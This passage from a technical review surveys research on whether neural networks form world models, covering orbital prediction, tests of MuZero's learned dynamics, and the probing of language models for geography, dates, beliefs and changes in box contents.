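| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A standard approximation from mechanics helps explain the difference. If $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $M$ is the star's mass and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, then

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{\lVert\mathbf r_t\rVert^3}.$$

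The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one adds the star's pull. A network given only two positions can predict the third by computing that pull. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and use the curve to predict the next one.

These results show that training a transformer to predict positions can produce an accurate representation of force, so the original failure was partly due to the set-up. However, the third change relied on knowing in advance that two positions are enough in Newtonian mechanics. Networks that saw more positions predicted orbits better, so the training objective did not favour Newton's description. An ellipse also correctly describes a single planet's orbit, and training on prediction does not favour a more general law over a narrower description that works as well or better.

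In their reply, Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test they criticised. They looked for forces with probes and did not fine-tune the network on a new task. They also used one planet and a star of fixed mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. It is still an open question whether their Newtonian network would learn the law of gravity from a few examples.

### What fine-tuning reveals and what it changes

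Another objection is that fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbital experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. On new solar systems, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning also made the planets' speed and distance from the star harder to read from the network's activations.

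The result weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that a poor map of space prevents a network from computing forces. But the comparison with fine-tuning is uneven, because the fine-tuning data for the force vectors had only one star mass, while the probe apparently learned from a more varied set of 10,000 systems. Narrow data may explain the poor force vectors in our own solar system, but not the wrong laws in the table above, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on varied star masses for that test. The probe did not recover a clean law either, since the best formula fitted to its output had a $1/r^2$ term plus an unexplained remainder.

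Fine-tuning can also make a pretrained network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly after pretraining. A linear probe recovered the energy from them with a correlation of only about 0.2, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. Much of the ability to predict energy must have come from the fine-tuning data.

A probe of the frozen network tests whether force can be read from its activations, not whether the network uses it. In their chess networks, Balogh and Jelasity found that the activation directions that mattered to the board probe were almost perpendicular to those that mattered to next-move prediction. They take this as a sign that the two rely on separate information, but unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway. Fine-tuning, by contrast, tests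 what the network can readily learn to do with its knowledge. Vafa and colleagues say they want to measure this, so for them a network that loses information about distance while learning about force fails the test.

A controlled experiment gives some support to both sides. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The networks learned from statements about distances, angles and other relations between 5,175 cities, identified by code numbers, not coordinates. They then fine-tuned the networks on a new angle task in which the cities in each question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the networks, although their pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other.

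Much of this difference came from what the networks had learned in pretraining. When Yang and Park trained two poor networks to match the internal activations of a good one, the poor networks' accuracy after fine-tuning rose from around chance to about 28%. Training a poor network to match the good one's outputs did not help. A fine-tuning test can therefore reveal a real property of a pretrained network that its loss does not show. The difference between networks also means that a result from one network may depend on its random seed, and the main orbital results come from a single pretrained transformer.

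Most of the poor networks still learned the fine-tuning task itself by reshaping their representations. When Yang and Park limited how fast the representations could change, the poor networks could no longer fit the task well, while the good ones learned it and generalised. Limiting this rate of change might make fine-tuning a better test of what a network has already learned.

The result can also depend on the new task. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) fine-tuned a transformer that had been trained on seven tasks about cities, adding 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The network could use the new cities in its other tasks when it had learned about them from questions about angles, but not when it had learned about them from questions about distances. The pretrained network was the same in both cases, so failure on one new task doesn't show that a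 network lacks a reusable map.

Training a network to predict the state explicitly may make what it learns easier to reuse. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained some transformers to predict only Rubik's Cube moves and others to predict the cube's state as well. State prediction made the cube's state easier to read from the activations and easier to edit there. The networks trained this way also improved more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes.

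## Experiments on the model that MuZero learns

MuZero's dynamics function is a separate network, so researchers can test it more directly than a world model inside a language model. They can feed it a sequence of actions and compare its predictions with the real game, have the search use the real game instead, or switch the search off and see how much worse MuZero plays.

### How much the search adds

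The strongest evidence that the learned model works is the Go test by Schrittwieser and colleagues, in which MuZero performed as well as AlphaZero with up to 10 seconds of search per move. A 10-second search runs roughly 80,000 simulations, a hundred times as many as in training, and looks further ahead than the five steps on which the model was trained. Extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go.

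The Go test compares two separately trained programs, so it does not isolate the effect of the learned model. MuZero's policy and value predictions differ from AlphaZero's and could have compensated for errors in its learned dynamics. A cleaner test changes only one part of a single program.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of this kind on eight tasks. MuZero uses search to compute its training targets and to choose moves during both training and testing. In the table, the trained policy chooses every test move without search, and the columns differ in how training used search. A score of 0 matches the performance of an untrained network, and 100 matches that of the full MuZero.

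| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| *Hero* (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a toy version with varying mazes) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
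| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

For the median task, a program that searched throughout training kept about 90% of its score when it stopped searching. Acrobot and Go were the clear exceptions. In Go, its win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%. In most of the tasks, the model contributes mainly by improving what the policy learns. Training with searches only two steps deep still gave reasonable results in Sokoban and Go.

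Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the real game at test time, in every task except Go. The median gain over normal MuZero was only about 2 percentage points. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, scores more than doubled at 625 simulations, but the simulator also provided information about when the ghosts would stop being edible, which MuZero could not infer from the four frames it received. With the learned model, 625 simulations gave a median score 4.7 points below that of normal MuZero, which used 10 to 50 in these tasks. This may be because small errors in the model compound as the search gets deeper.

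To test transfer, Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then ran it on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Search with the real game, which is a perfect model, helped somewhat more, but scores levelled off far below those of a program trained on the new mazes. The gap remained because the policy and value predictions that guided the search did not transfer well.

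### Value errors on likely and unlikely actions

A good score does not show how accurate the model is, since the policy may be doing most of the work. He and colleagues measured the model's accuracy directly. They trained 30 MuZero programs on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*. For a sequence of $h$ actions from a given state, they compared the discounted rewards the game gave with those the model predicted:

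$$\text{error}=\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\right|,$$

where $r$ is a real reward and $\hat r$ a predicted one. Suppose the discount is 0.9, three actions earn 0, 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0, 0.7 and 0.1. The true total is 0.9 and the predicted total is 0.71, so the error is 0.19. To score the model on a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged the differences over the action sequences the policy would produce and took the absolute value at the end. This is a lenient measure, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

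The first test used the policy that had collected the model's training data, which should be the easiest policy for the model. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. The longest horizons were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in *Breakout*, the same lengths over which the model was unrolled in training. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for this policy and within the range it had trained on.

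He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to play them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three games and at every stage of training they examined. This pattern seemed to strengthen during training, probably because the policy becomes more deterministic, so new games contain fewer alternatives for the model to learn from.

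Many unlikely sequences consist of bad moves that no sensible player would consider, so errors about them may do little harm. He and colleagues therefore also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same program's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. These errors matter more for planning, because a search can't find a better way to play if the model predicts the wrong value for it. The effect was smaller in *Breakout*, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps.

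### Search without the policy's guidance

To test how well the model supports planning by itself, He and colleagues replaced the policy's priors in the search with equal priors for all actions, and the value predictions at the end of each branch with random play inside the model. This unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much worse than the same search with the real game.

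They then restored the policy's priors but kept the random play. With enough simulations, search with the learned model now beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with the real game did. In Breakout, it never beat the policy alone.

These tests rely on the model for more steps than MuZero normally does. In Lunar Lander, random play could continue until the search was 128 steps deep, while training had unrolled the model for ten. MuZero normally stops a branch at its first new state and uses the value function to estimate the rest. This difference may also explain why searching with the real game instead of the learned model helped so much more here than in the tests by Hamrick and colleagues, who kept the value function. The *Breakout* failure is particularly hard to interpret, because removing the policy's guidance didn't hurt search with the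 learned model more than search with the real game.

The value function is also unreliable for unfamiliar actions. Hamrick and colleagues tried a breadth-first search, which tries all actions at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed even when the search used the real game, with the value function as its only learned part. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search of five steps tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. This did far worse than the policy alone. Actions that MuZero seldom takes lead to states it has seldom visited, and one large overestimate among those states is enough to make the search choose a bad action.

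Normal MuZero avoids much of this through the prior in its selection score. Suppose a position has two actions, A and B, and A's value stays at 0.5 on the rescaled range. If both have a prior of 0.5, the search first tries B after two simulations on A. If B's prior is 0.05, that takes 98 simulations, about twice the total that MuZero runs per move in Atari. The model's value for B could then be badly wrong without affecting the move.

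The policy is trained to match the search's choices, and those choices produce the games from which the model learns. The model has therefore had plenty of training on most actions with high priors. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues found that searches guided by the policy stayed closer to its preferred actions than searches with equal priors did, and that the model's value errors along the simulated paths were smaller.

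The same protection limits how much MuZero can gain from planning, because it discourages the search from trying unusual moves that might improve the policy. He et al. suspect that the model helps mostly by giving MuZero a richer way to compute values and policies, and less by letting it discover new strategies through search. This explanation fits most of the results above, but fits Go less well.

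### How predicted states drift

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the states MuZero predicts with its dynamics function match those it encodes from real observations. The comparison used MountainCar, a task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The true state is just the car's position and velocity. MuZero's internal state had four numbers, which the researchers projected into three dimensions so they could plot it.

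The encoded states formed a bent and stretched version of the grid of positions and velocities. This alone is weak evidence of a learned world model, because the network receives the position and velocity as input. The distortion is more informative. Some neighbouring points in the true grid have very different values, because the car has to take a long route from one to the other. MuZero's encoding moved such points far apart and placed states close together when the car could easily move between them. The loss has no term for these distances, so training on rewards, values and policies led the network to represent something about how the car moves.

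De Vries and colleagues repeatedly found that the predicted states in a successful run moved into a completely different region from the encoded ones. This drift can waste training if what the network learns about a position from one kind of state does not carry over to the other, but it is not necessarily an error.

The first remedy pulled predicted states towards encoded ones, much like EfficientZero's consistency loss, and the second trained a decoder to recover the observation from predicted states. Neither helped in Cart Pole, where MuZero solved the task in about 75% of runs and an AlphaZero-style program with a perfect model solved it in every run. Both made learning faster in MountainCar, where the consistency loss helped more. The results may differ between the two tasks because MountainCar rewards the car only at the goal, so the ordinary loss provides little training signal at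 first.

De Vries and colleagues also "blindfolded" the programs by giving them the true state only once every so many steps. All versions still solved MountainCar with ten steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One version with a consistency loss still solved it with 200 steps between observations. Episodes last at most 200 steps, so this version received only the starting state and then relied on its model. The test used one run per version, but it shows that a value-oriented model can sometimes track a simple environment for much longer than its training required.

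### Redrawing boards and screens

Guei, Ju and colleagues used decoders to turn MuZero's internal states back into pictures in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024). They studied 9×9 Go, Gomoku (placing five stones in a row on a 15×15 board), *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong*. In the board games, the decoder drew the stones accurately for positions from recent training games. The boards were still good after a few steps of the dynamics function, but they were blurry by 20 steps.

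The decoded Atari screens were less accurate than the decoded boards. Their outlines were mostly right, but small moving objects, such as the ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man*, blurred or vanished. When the researchers unrolled the model over a whole game, the decoded boards in Go and Gomoku followed the real game closely. The decoded Atari screens stayed close to the real ones over five steps, the length used in training, but not over whole games.

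This experiment does not show what unmodified MuZero learns, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero. The decoder's errors therefore changed the rest of the network too, and pushed the internal states to keep information about the picture. For the Atari games, they also added a consistency loss. The decoded pictures in *Breakout* were much clearer with that loss, which agrees with the decoding experiments on EfficientZero.

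The extra losses had little effect on play. The decoder made the Go and Gomoku programs slightly stronger, lowered the *Breakout* score from 383 to 359 and raised the *Ms. Pac-Man* score from 3,733 to 4,529. Hamrick and colleagues had also found that a reconstruction loss hardly changed MuZero's final scores, though the scores usually began to improve sooner. But these were small programs, and the original MuZero scored about 243,000 in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Some of the blurring might disappear in a stronger program.

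A blurry picture also doesn't prove that the information is missing. The *Breakout* decoder could not draw the ball even from the encoding of the current screen. Yet MuZero's policy uses the same encoding to move the paddle, and it could hardly score 359 without some information about where the ball is. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

The board results, by contrast, may look better than they are. Redrawing the current board requires no inference, since the board is in the input. In Gomoku, stones never move or leave the board, so a network can get every later position right by adding each new stone to the old board. Go is a better test because stones can be captured. With a weaker decoder loss, the mistakes in Go appeared around a ko, where players could capture single stones back and forth indefinitely if the rules didn't forbid repeating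 the position.

Guei and colleagues also decoded the states in a Gomoku search tree. The decoded states were clear for legal positions but blurry after an illegal move, such as placing a stone on an occupied point. The search often continued past the end of the game, especially when few moves were left. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the predicted value still favoured Black. The model had learned that moves after the end of a game don't change the result, and over 500 games its values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end.

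### Why the errors do less harm in Go

Guei and colleagues suggest that the search averages out many of the model's errors. An action's score in the tree is the mean of many predicted values, so if one is 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low, the errors cancel. To test this, they took positions from real games and compared the average value of several predicted states with that of the corresponding encoded states. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 steps had much smaller errors than single predictions. In *Pong*, averaging made no difference because most of the errors were in the same direction, but the errors stayed within a limited range.

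They also argue mathematically that the search still converges on the best move if the average error for each action shrinks to zero as simulations accumulate. The argument is sound, but the condition is strong. The evidence for it comes from moves that MuZero played, and the errors on other moves may be larger and less balanced. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) adds that planners search for the highest predicted value, so they tend to find the places where a model overestimates value, even if its average accuracy is good.

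More search still made the Go and Gomoku programs stronger, but scores in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man* fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. This may be partly because a Go board shows almost everything that matters and changes by fixed rules, while an Atari game may depend on small objects and hidden timers. Search can also help more in Go, because even a well-trained policy misses tactics that a few moves of lookahead would reveal.

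The tests differed too. The original Go experiment used a large network trained on an enormous number of games, and both the policy and the value function guided its search. He and colleagues removed that guidance and used much smaller programs. The strong Go result therefore shows that the model is accurate enough along the lines of play a strong policy considers. It doesn't show how well the model handles moves the policy dismisses, and none of these studies ran an unguided search in Go.

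### Which errors matter

Newer work on value-aware models, which are trained to be accurate where accuracy affects value, tries to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) finds that the size of a model's decision-relevant errors, not its total error, predicts how well a planner does with it. When noise was added only to irrelevant features, the planner behaved as it did with a perfect model. The paper also points out that earlier research on MuZero and its relatives did not compare models with the same total error but different kinds of errors.

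*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* similarly argues that researchers should state the policies, values and outcomes for which a model needs to be accurate. By this standard, a MuZero model may be adequate even if it misjudges absurd moves, but not if it undervalues the policy it would have learned next. The errors that He and colleagues found across training stages are therefore more worrying than the errors on unlikely sequences.

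Voelcker and colleagues provide evidence about how to reduce the harm. In simulated control of a four-legged dog, models with random outcomes did better than deterministic ones, even though the simulator is deterministic, possibly because randomness makes it harder for the value function to exploit a particular error in the model. In their humanoid tasks, a value-aware loss achieved more than trivial performance only when combined with a consistency loss. Value targets may be enough in principle, but the model seems to need a richer training signal to become useful in hard tasks.

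### How these tests compare with those on sequence models

Some of the MuZero experiments closely resemble the behavioural tests on sequence models, because in both, good performance on familiar sequences hid errors elsewhere. The taxi networks trained on shortest paths gave excellent routes until a random turn took them off course. Similarly, MuZero's model is accurate for the actions MuZero usually takes but less accurate for those it rarely takes. These errors affect MuZero's search less because the policy steers it away from most of the rarely taken actions.

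Comparing predicted states with encoded ones is similar to the compression test, which checks whether a network treats two routes to the same state alike. For MuZero, the fair comparison is between the values and policies computed from the two state vectors, not between the vectors themselves. Guei and colleagues found that the differences in values and policies generally grew as the model was unrolled further, and grew less in the board games than in Atari.

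The studies of MuZero's internal states are weaker than the best work on Othello-GPT. The decoder of Guei and colleagues helped to shape the network whose states it decoded, whereas the Othello probes left the trained network unchanged. None of the four studies edited a chosen fact in MuZero's internal state to see whether the predicted moves changed. MuZero computes every policy and value from its internal state, but these experiments do not establish which facts in that state it uses.

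In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) ran such edits on IRIS and DIAMOND, two reconstructive models of *Breakout* and *Pong*. IRIS is a transformer that predicts screens as sequences of tokens, and DIAMOND generates screens with a diffusion network. Linear probes could read object positions and the score from both models, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction produced correlated changes in the models' predictions, which suggests that the models use this information. But both models train on whole screens, so their objective favors representing the ball and the paddle even where these don't affect the reward.

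## World representations inside language models trained on ordinary text

In the earlier experiments on board games, taxi routes and Atari games, a program could compute the true state. Nobody has such a program for a novel or a news report. Researchers looking for world representations in models trained on ordinary text therefore study small parts of the world where they know the facts. Some write short texts about a few objects and record where each object is. Others use public facts, such as a city's coordinates.

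A city's coordinates are the same in every text, so a model can store them in its weights during training and recall them when the city is named. But the model has to work out the contents of a box in a story from the text itself, and those contents change when a character empties the box. A model could therefore represent the locations of cities very accurately and still lose track of what is in the box.

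How much a result shows about next-token prediction also depends on how the model was trained. A base model has only been pretrained, which for most current models means learning to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A chat assistant has also been fine-tuned and often trained with reinforcement learning, so those later stages may have contributed to its representations.

### Beakers and text adventures

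In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether language models track a changing situation. They used two small worlds, Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text lists the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld generates text adventures with doors, chests and keys. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, the chest is then empty, even if the text doesn't say so.

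Li, Nye and Andreas used BART and T5. Both models were pretrained to restore passages with missing or scrambled parts, so they did not learn by next-token prediction alone. The researchers then fine-tuned them to continue Alchemy and TextWorld texts, and trained linear probes to read facts such as "the second beaker has 3 green" from the activations. The table shows the percentage of beakers or game objects for which a probe got every fact right.

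| Source of the answer | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Guessing that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guessing the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

Most of the state information the probe could read came from pretraining on general text, since T5 scored only slightly lower without the fine-tuning. The Alchemy score is less impressive than it looks, because guessing that nothing has changed is right for 62.7% of beakers, and T5 closes only about a third of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. In TextWorld, it closes about 83% of the gap between the best simple guess and a perfect score. The probe got every object's state right in 14% of Alchemy texts and 54% of TextWorld texts.

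The editing experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers wrote pairs of texts with the same starting beakers, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other with an instruction to empty the second. In the activations for the first text, they replaced the part belonging to the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other text. The edited activations imply that both beakers are empty, although no real text had produced them. T5's next instruction made sense for two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure was 58%, compared with 20% and 16%.

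The probes in this experiment read a beaker's final contents from the representations of the words that describe its initial contents. This works in BART and T5 because their encoders let each word draw on the words after it. In current GPT-style models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the representation of a beaker's opening description can't reflect a later instruction to empty it. These models have to store the updated information elsewhere or compute it when needed.

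### A stored map of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for stored facts instead. They used the base versions of Llama-2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so their results reflect training on next-token prediction alone. They ran about 40,000 place names through each model, saved the activations at the last token of each name and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from them. They did the same with dates, such as the death years of 37,500 historical figures.

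For the largest model, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for years of death and 0.75 for the dates of news headlines. It was only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Nonlinear probes did little better. Accuracy improved with model size and rose through the first half of the layers. Putting ten random tokens in front of a name made the information harder to read, even though these facts do not depend on context.

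Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the geometry of their world map came from the probe rather than the model. If the model represented only which country each place is in, a probe trained on real coordinates could still draw a good map by learning the average position of each country. They therefore trained probes with one whole country left out. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16 for the largest model. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. This rules out a model that represents only separate country labels, but not one that also groups countries into larger regions.

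The researchers also found single neurons whose activation varied with place or time. The activation of one neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers fixed this neuron's activation at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a work "was written in 19…". This changed the decade the model predicted for each of the three works they tested, a song, a film and a book. The result is causal evidence that the model uses date information, but it comes from only one neuron and three titles.

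### How much of the map comes from word associations

The names of places in the same region tend to appear near the same words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result this could explain. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. A place name is represented by the average of its words' vectors, and no network processes it. A second version used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, so places or people that share a name get different vectors. The table covers the places and people for which article vectors exist.

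| Representation | $R^2$, latitude | $R^2$, longitude | Median error for places | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a smaller base model | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places farther west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

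Barenholtz also shows that a high $R^2$ proves little here. Guessing the average position of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude, better than Llama-2. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for the averaged word vectors. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, a harder test than leaving out a country, every representation predicted that continent's coordinates less accurately than guessing their average would have.

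The paper concludes that decoding alone can't distinguish a representation of the world from fixed word associations. This is right about the headline scores, but some of the paper's other results favour Llama-2. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the error for the article vectors, even though the article vectors have the advantage of already identifying which place a name refers to. Barenholtz also removed everything that linearly encodes the country from Llama-2's activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Its predictions correlated with latitude within countries at 0.55, and still at 0.46 after Barenholtz removed what the static vectors share. Llama-2 therefore encodes more local geography than the original probe suggests. Using this information would do little to reduce the error of a probe fitted to the whole world, because nearly all the variation in coordinates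 is between countries.

Word associations and world models are partly compatible explanations, because a network trained only on text has to learn geography from how people write about places. A more useful comparison is between what the model has at its input and what its layers add. Llama-2's input vectors, averaged over each name, gave an $R^2$ of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, and its best layer gave 0.88 for both. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count a world model as learned only if an equally simple probe cannot read it from the input. By that definition, the rough layout of the continents barely qualifies, and the case is stronger for the more precise positions.

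### When the probe might do the work

Another worry is that a probe may learn to compute a fact on its own instead of finding it in the model. Programs allow a precise test of this because their meaning is exact. In 2023, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a transformer from scratch, by next-token prediction, on small programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program ran, but not the states in between. Probes could still read those intermediate robot states from the model's activations.

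Jin and Rinard then gave the commands different meanings, as if "turn left" meant "turn right", and trained new probes to predict the states that the same programs would produce under those meanings. If the probes were interpreting the commands themselves, they should learn either set of meanings about as easily. The probes for the invented meanings did worse, so the original probes must have relied on something the transformer had already computed. This control is stronger than a comparison with random weights because it keeps the network and its activations the same.

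In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt applied probes to a model fine-tuned to follow instructions as it processed descriptions of people. They decoded the propositions that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist from the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." This requires identifying the names and jobs and working out which belong together. Probes developed on simple template sentences still worked when the researchers rewrote the descriptions as short stories or translated them into Spanish, so the probes weren't just matching the templates.

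The decoded propositions also matched the text even when the model's answers did not, such as when the model was maliciously instructed to answer falsely. This is useful for monitoring models, but it also shows that a model can represent a fact and still give an answer that contradicts it.

### Finding the right drink

Stories about people add another difficulty, because a character may be wrong about the situation. Tests based only on a model's answers have been an unreliable way to tell whether it tracks such false beliefs. Millière and Buckner recount that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard false-belief stories, but small changes to the stories sharply lowered its scores.

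Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined the computation instead. Their main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and they found similar results in two others. All three had training beyond next-token prediction. A typical story has Bob fill a bottle with beer and then Carla fill a cup with coffee, and asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The model finds the answer in four steps:

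1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the drink. This binds the three together.
3. At the end of the question, it has copies of the marks for Carla and the cup. Attention uses them to find the drink with matching marks and brings back that drink's own mark, which is "second".
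4. Attention then uses "second" to find the second drink in the story and brings back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. The mark at the end of the question works like a reference number that the model uses to fetch the right file.

They tested this account by copying activations between stories. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the correct answer is the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of this story's prompt into the run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because the activations already encoded the drink itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer to either story. At those layers, the activations therefore represented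 "the first drink" rather than "tea".

An association between Carla and tea would not easily explain this result, because the hypothesis predicted a specific wrong answer and the model gave it. However, the researchers used only stories that the model already answered correctly, so the experiment explains its successes without showing how often it succeeds. Each container is also filled only once, so the model needs to look up a record but never has to change one.

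### Tracking changes without a running record

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied how language models handle changes to a situation described in text. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, then give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B had to continue the text after "Box 1 contains the", without examples. These are the names of base models, so the results most likely reflect next-token training, which for CodeLlama included a large amount of code.

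Tang and colleagues found no sign that the models keep a list of all the boxes and update it after each instruction, which would be an obvious way to do the task. At the last token, linear probes for the box that held each object were less than 30% accurate on objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. These probes did no better on activations from the end of the last instruction, before the question. Probes for only whether an object was in the box the question was about were nearly 90% accurate at the last token, where chance was about 50%.

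The model appears to gather the relevant information from the whole text at once, when the question arrives. The probes also did not show the box's earlier contents in earlier layers followed by its final contents in later ones. That order would be expected if the model replayed the relevant instructions one at a time in successive layers once the question identified the box.

This is compatible with good next-token prediction, because a transformer can attend to earlier tokens instead of carrying a complete state forward. MuZero's dynamics function cannot use earlier observations directly, so any information missing from its internal state remains unavailable for the rest of the search.

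CodeLlama processes the two main instructions differently. When it reads "Put the watch into Box 1", it binds the watch to the box much as it binds items in the opening list. It uses mostly different attention heads to do this, but passes on the same kind of order information in the same part of its activations. This order information resembles the marks in the lookback mechanism, which suggests that such marks do not depend on instruction tuning.

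For "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model adds a tag to the word "jar" that lowers the chance of "jar" as a later answer. The tag doesn't depend on the box. When the researchers erased it, the model began to list the jar again. The probe also found a correct, box-specific record of the removal at the box number, but the model doesn't use it, since erasing it had no effect on whether the model listed the removed object.

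In the original test texts, each object appears in only one box, so a tag that removes the jar from every box always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote three new kinds of text, 300 of each, in which such a tag would not always give the right answer. The table shows how often the models left out an object that should have been listed.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
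| An instruction removes an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| An instruction removes one of two objects with the same name | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes an object and another puts it in a new box | 62% | 1% |

The failures in the second row are the clearest because there is nothing to misread. If one pill leaves Box 0, the other is still in Box 3. In the first row, the instruction contradicts the text, and a person might also wonder whether the writer had mixed up the boxes.

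Erasing the tag at whichever layer worked best restored the missing object in about 60% to 75% of the failures of the first two kinds, but in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures of the third kind, where the model also has to get the order of two instructions right. Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever failed there, so the larger model must have some way of letting a later instruction override the tag.

These results show a world representation that works in familiar cases and fails outside them. They also show why probing accuracy can mislead in both directions. The models lack the full list of boxes that one might expect, but they contain a better record of removals than their answers suggest. Tang and colleagues found that this record weakens as the number of instructions grows, while the tag on the object stays fairly stable. They suggest that this is one reason language models do better when they write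 out intermediate steps, since each step then depends on a shorter stretch of text.

### Combining many changes in a few layers

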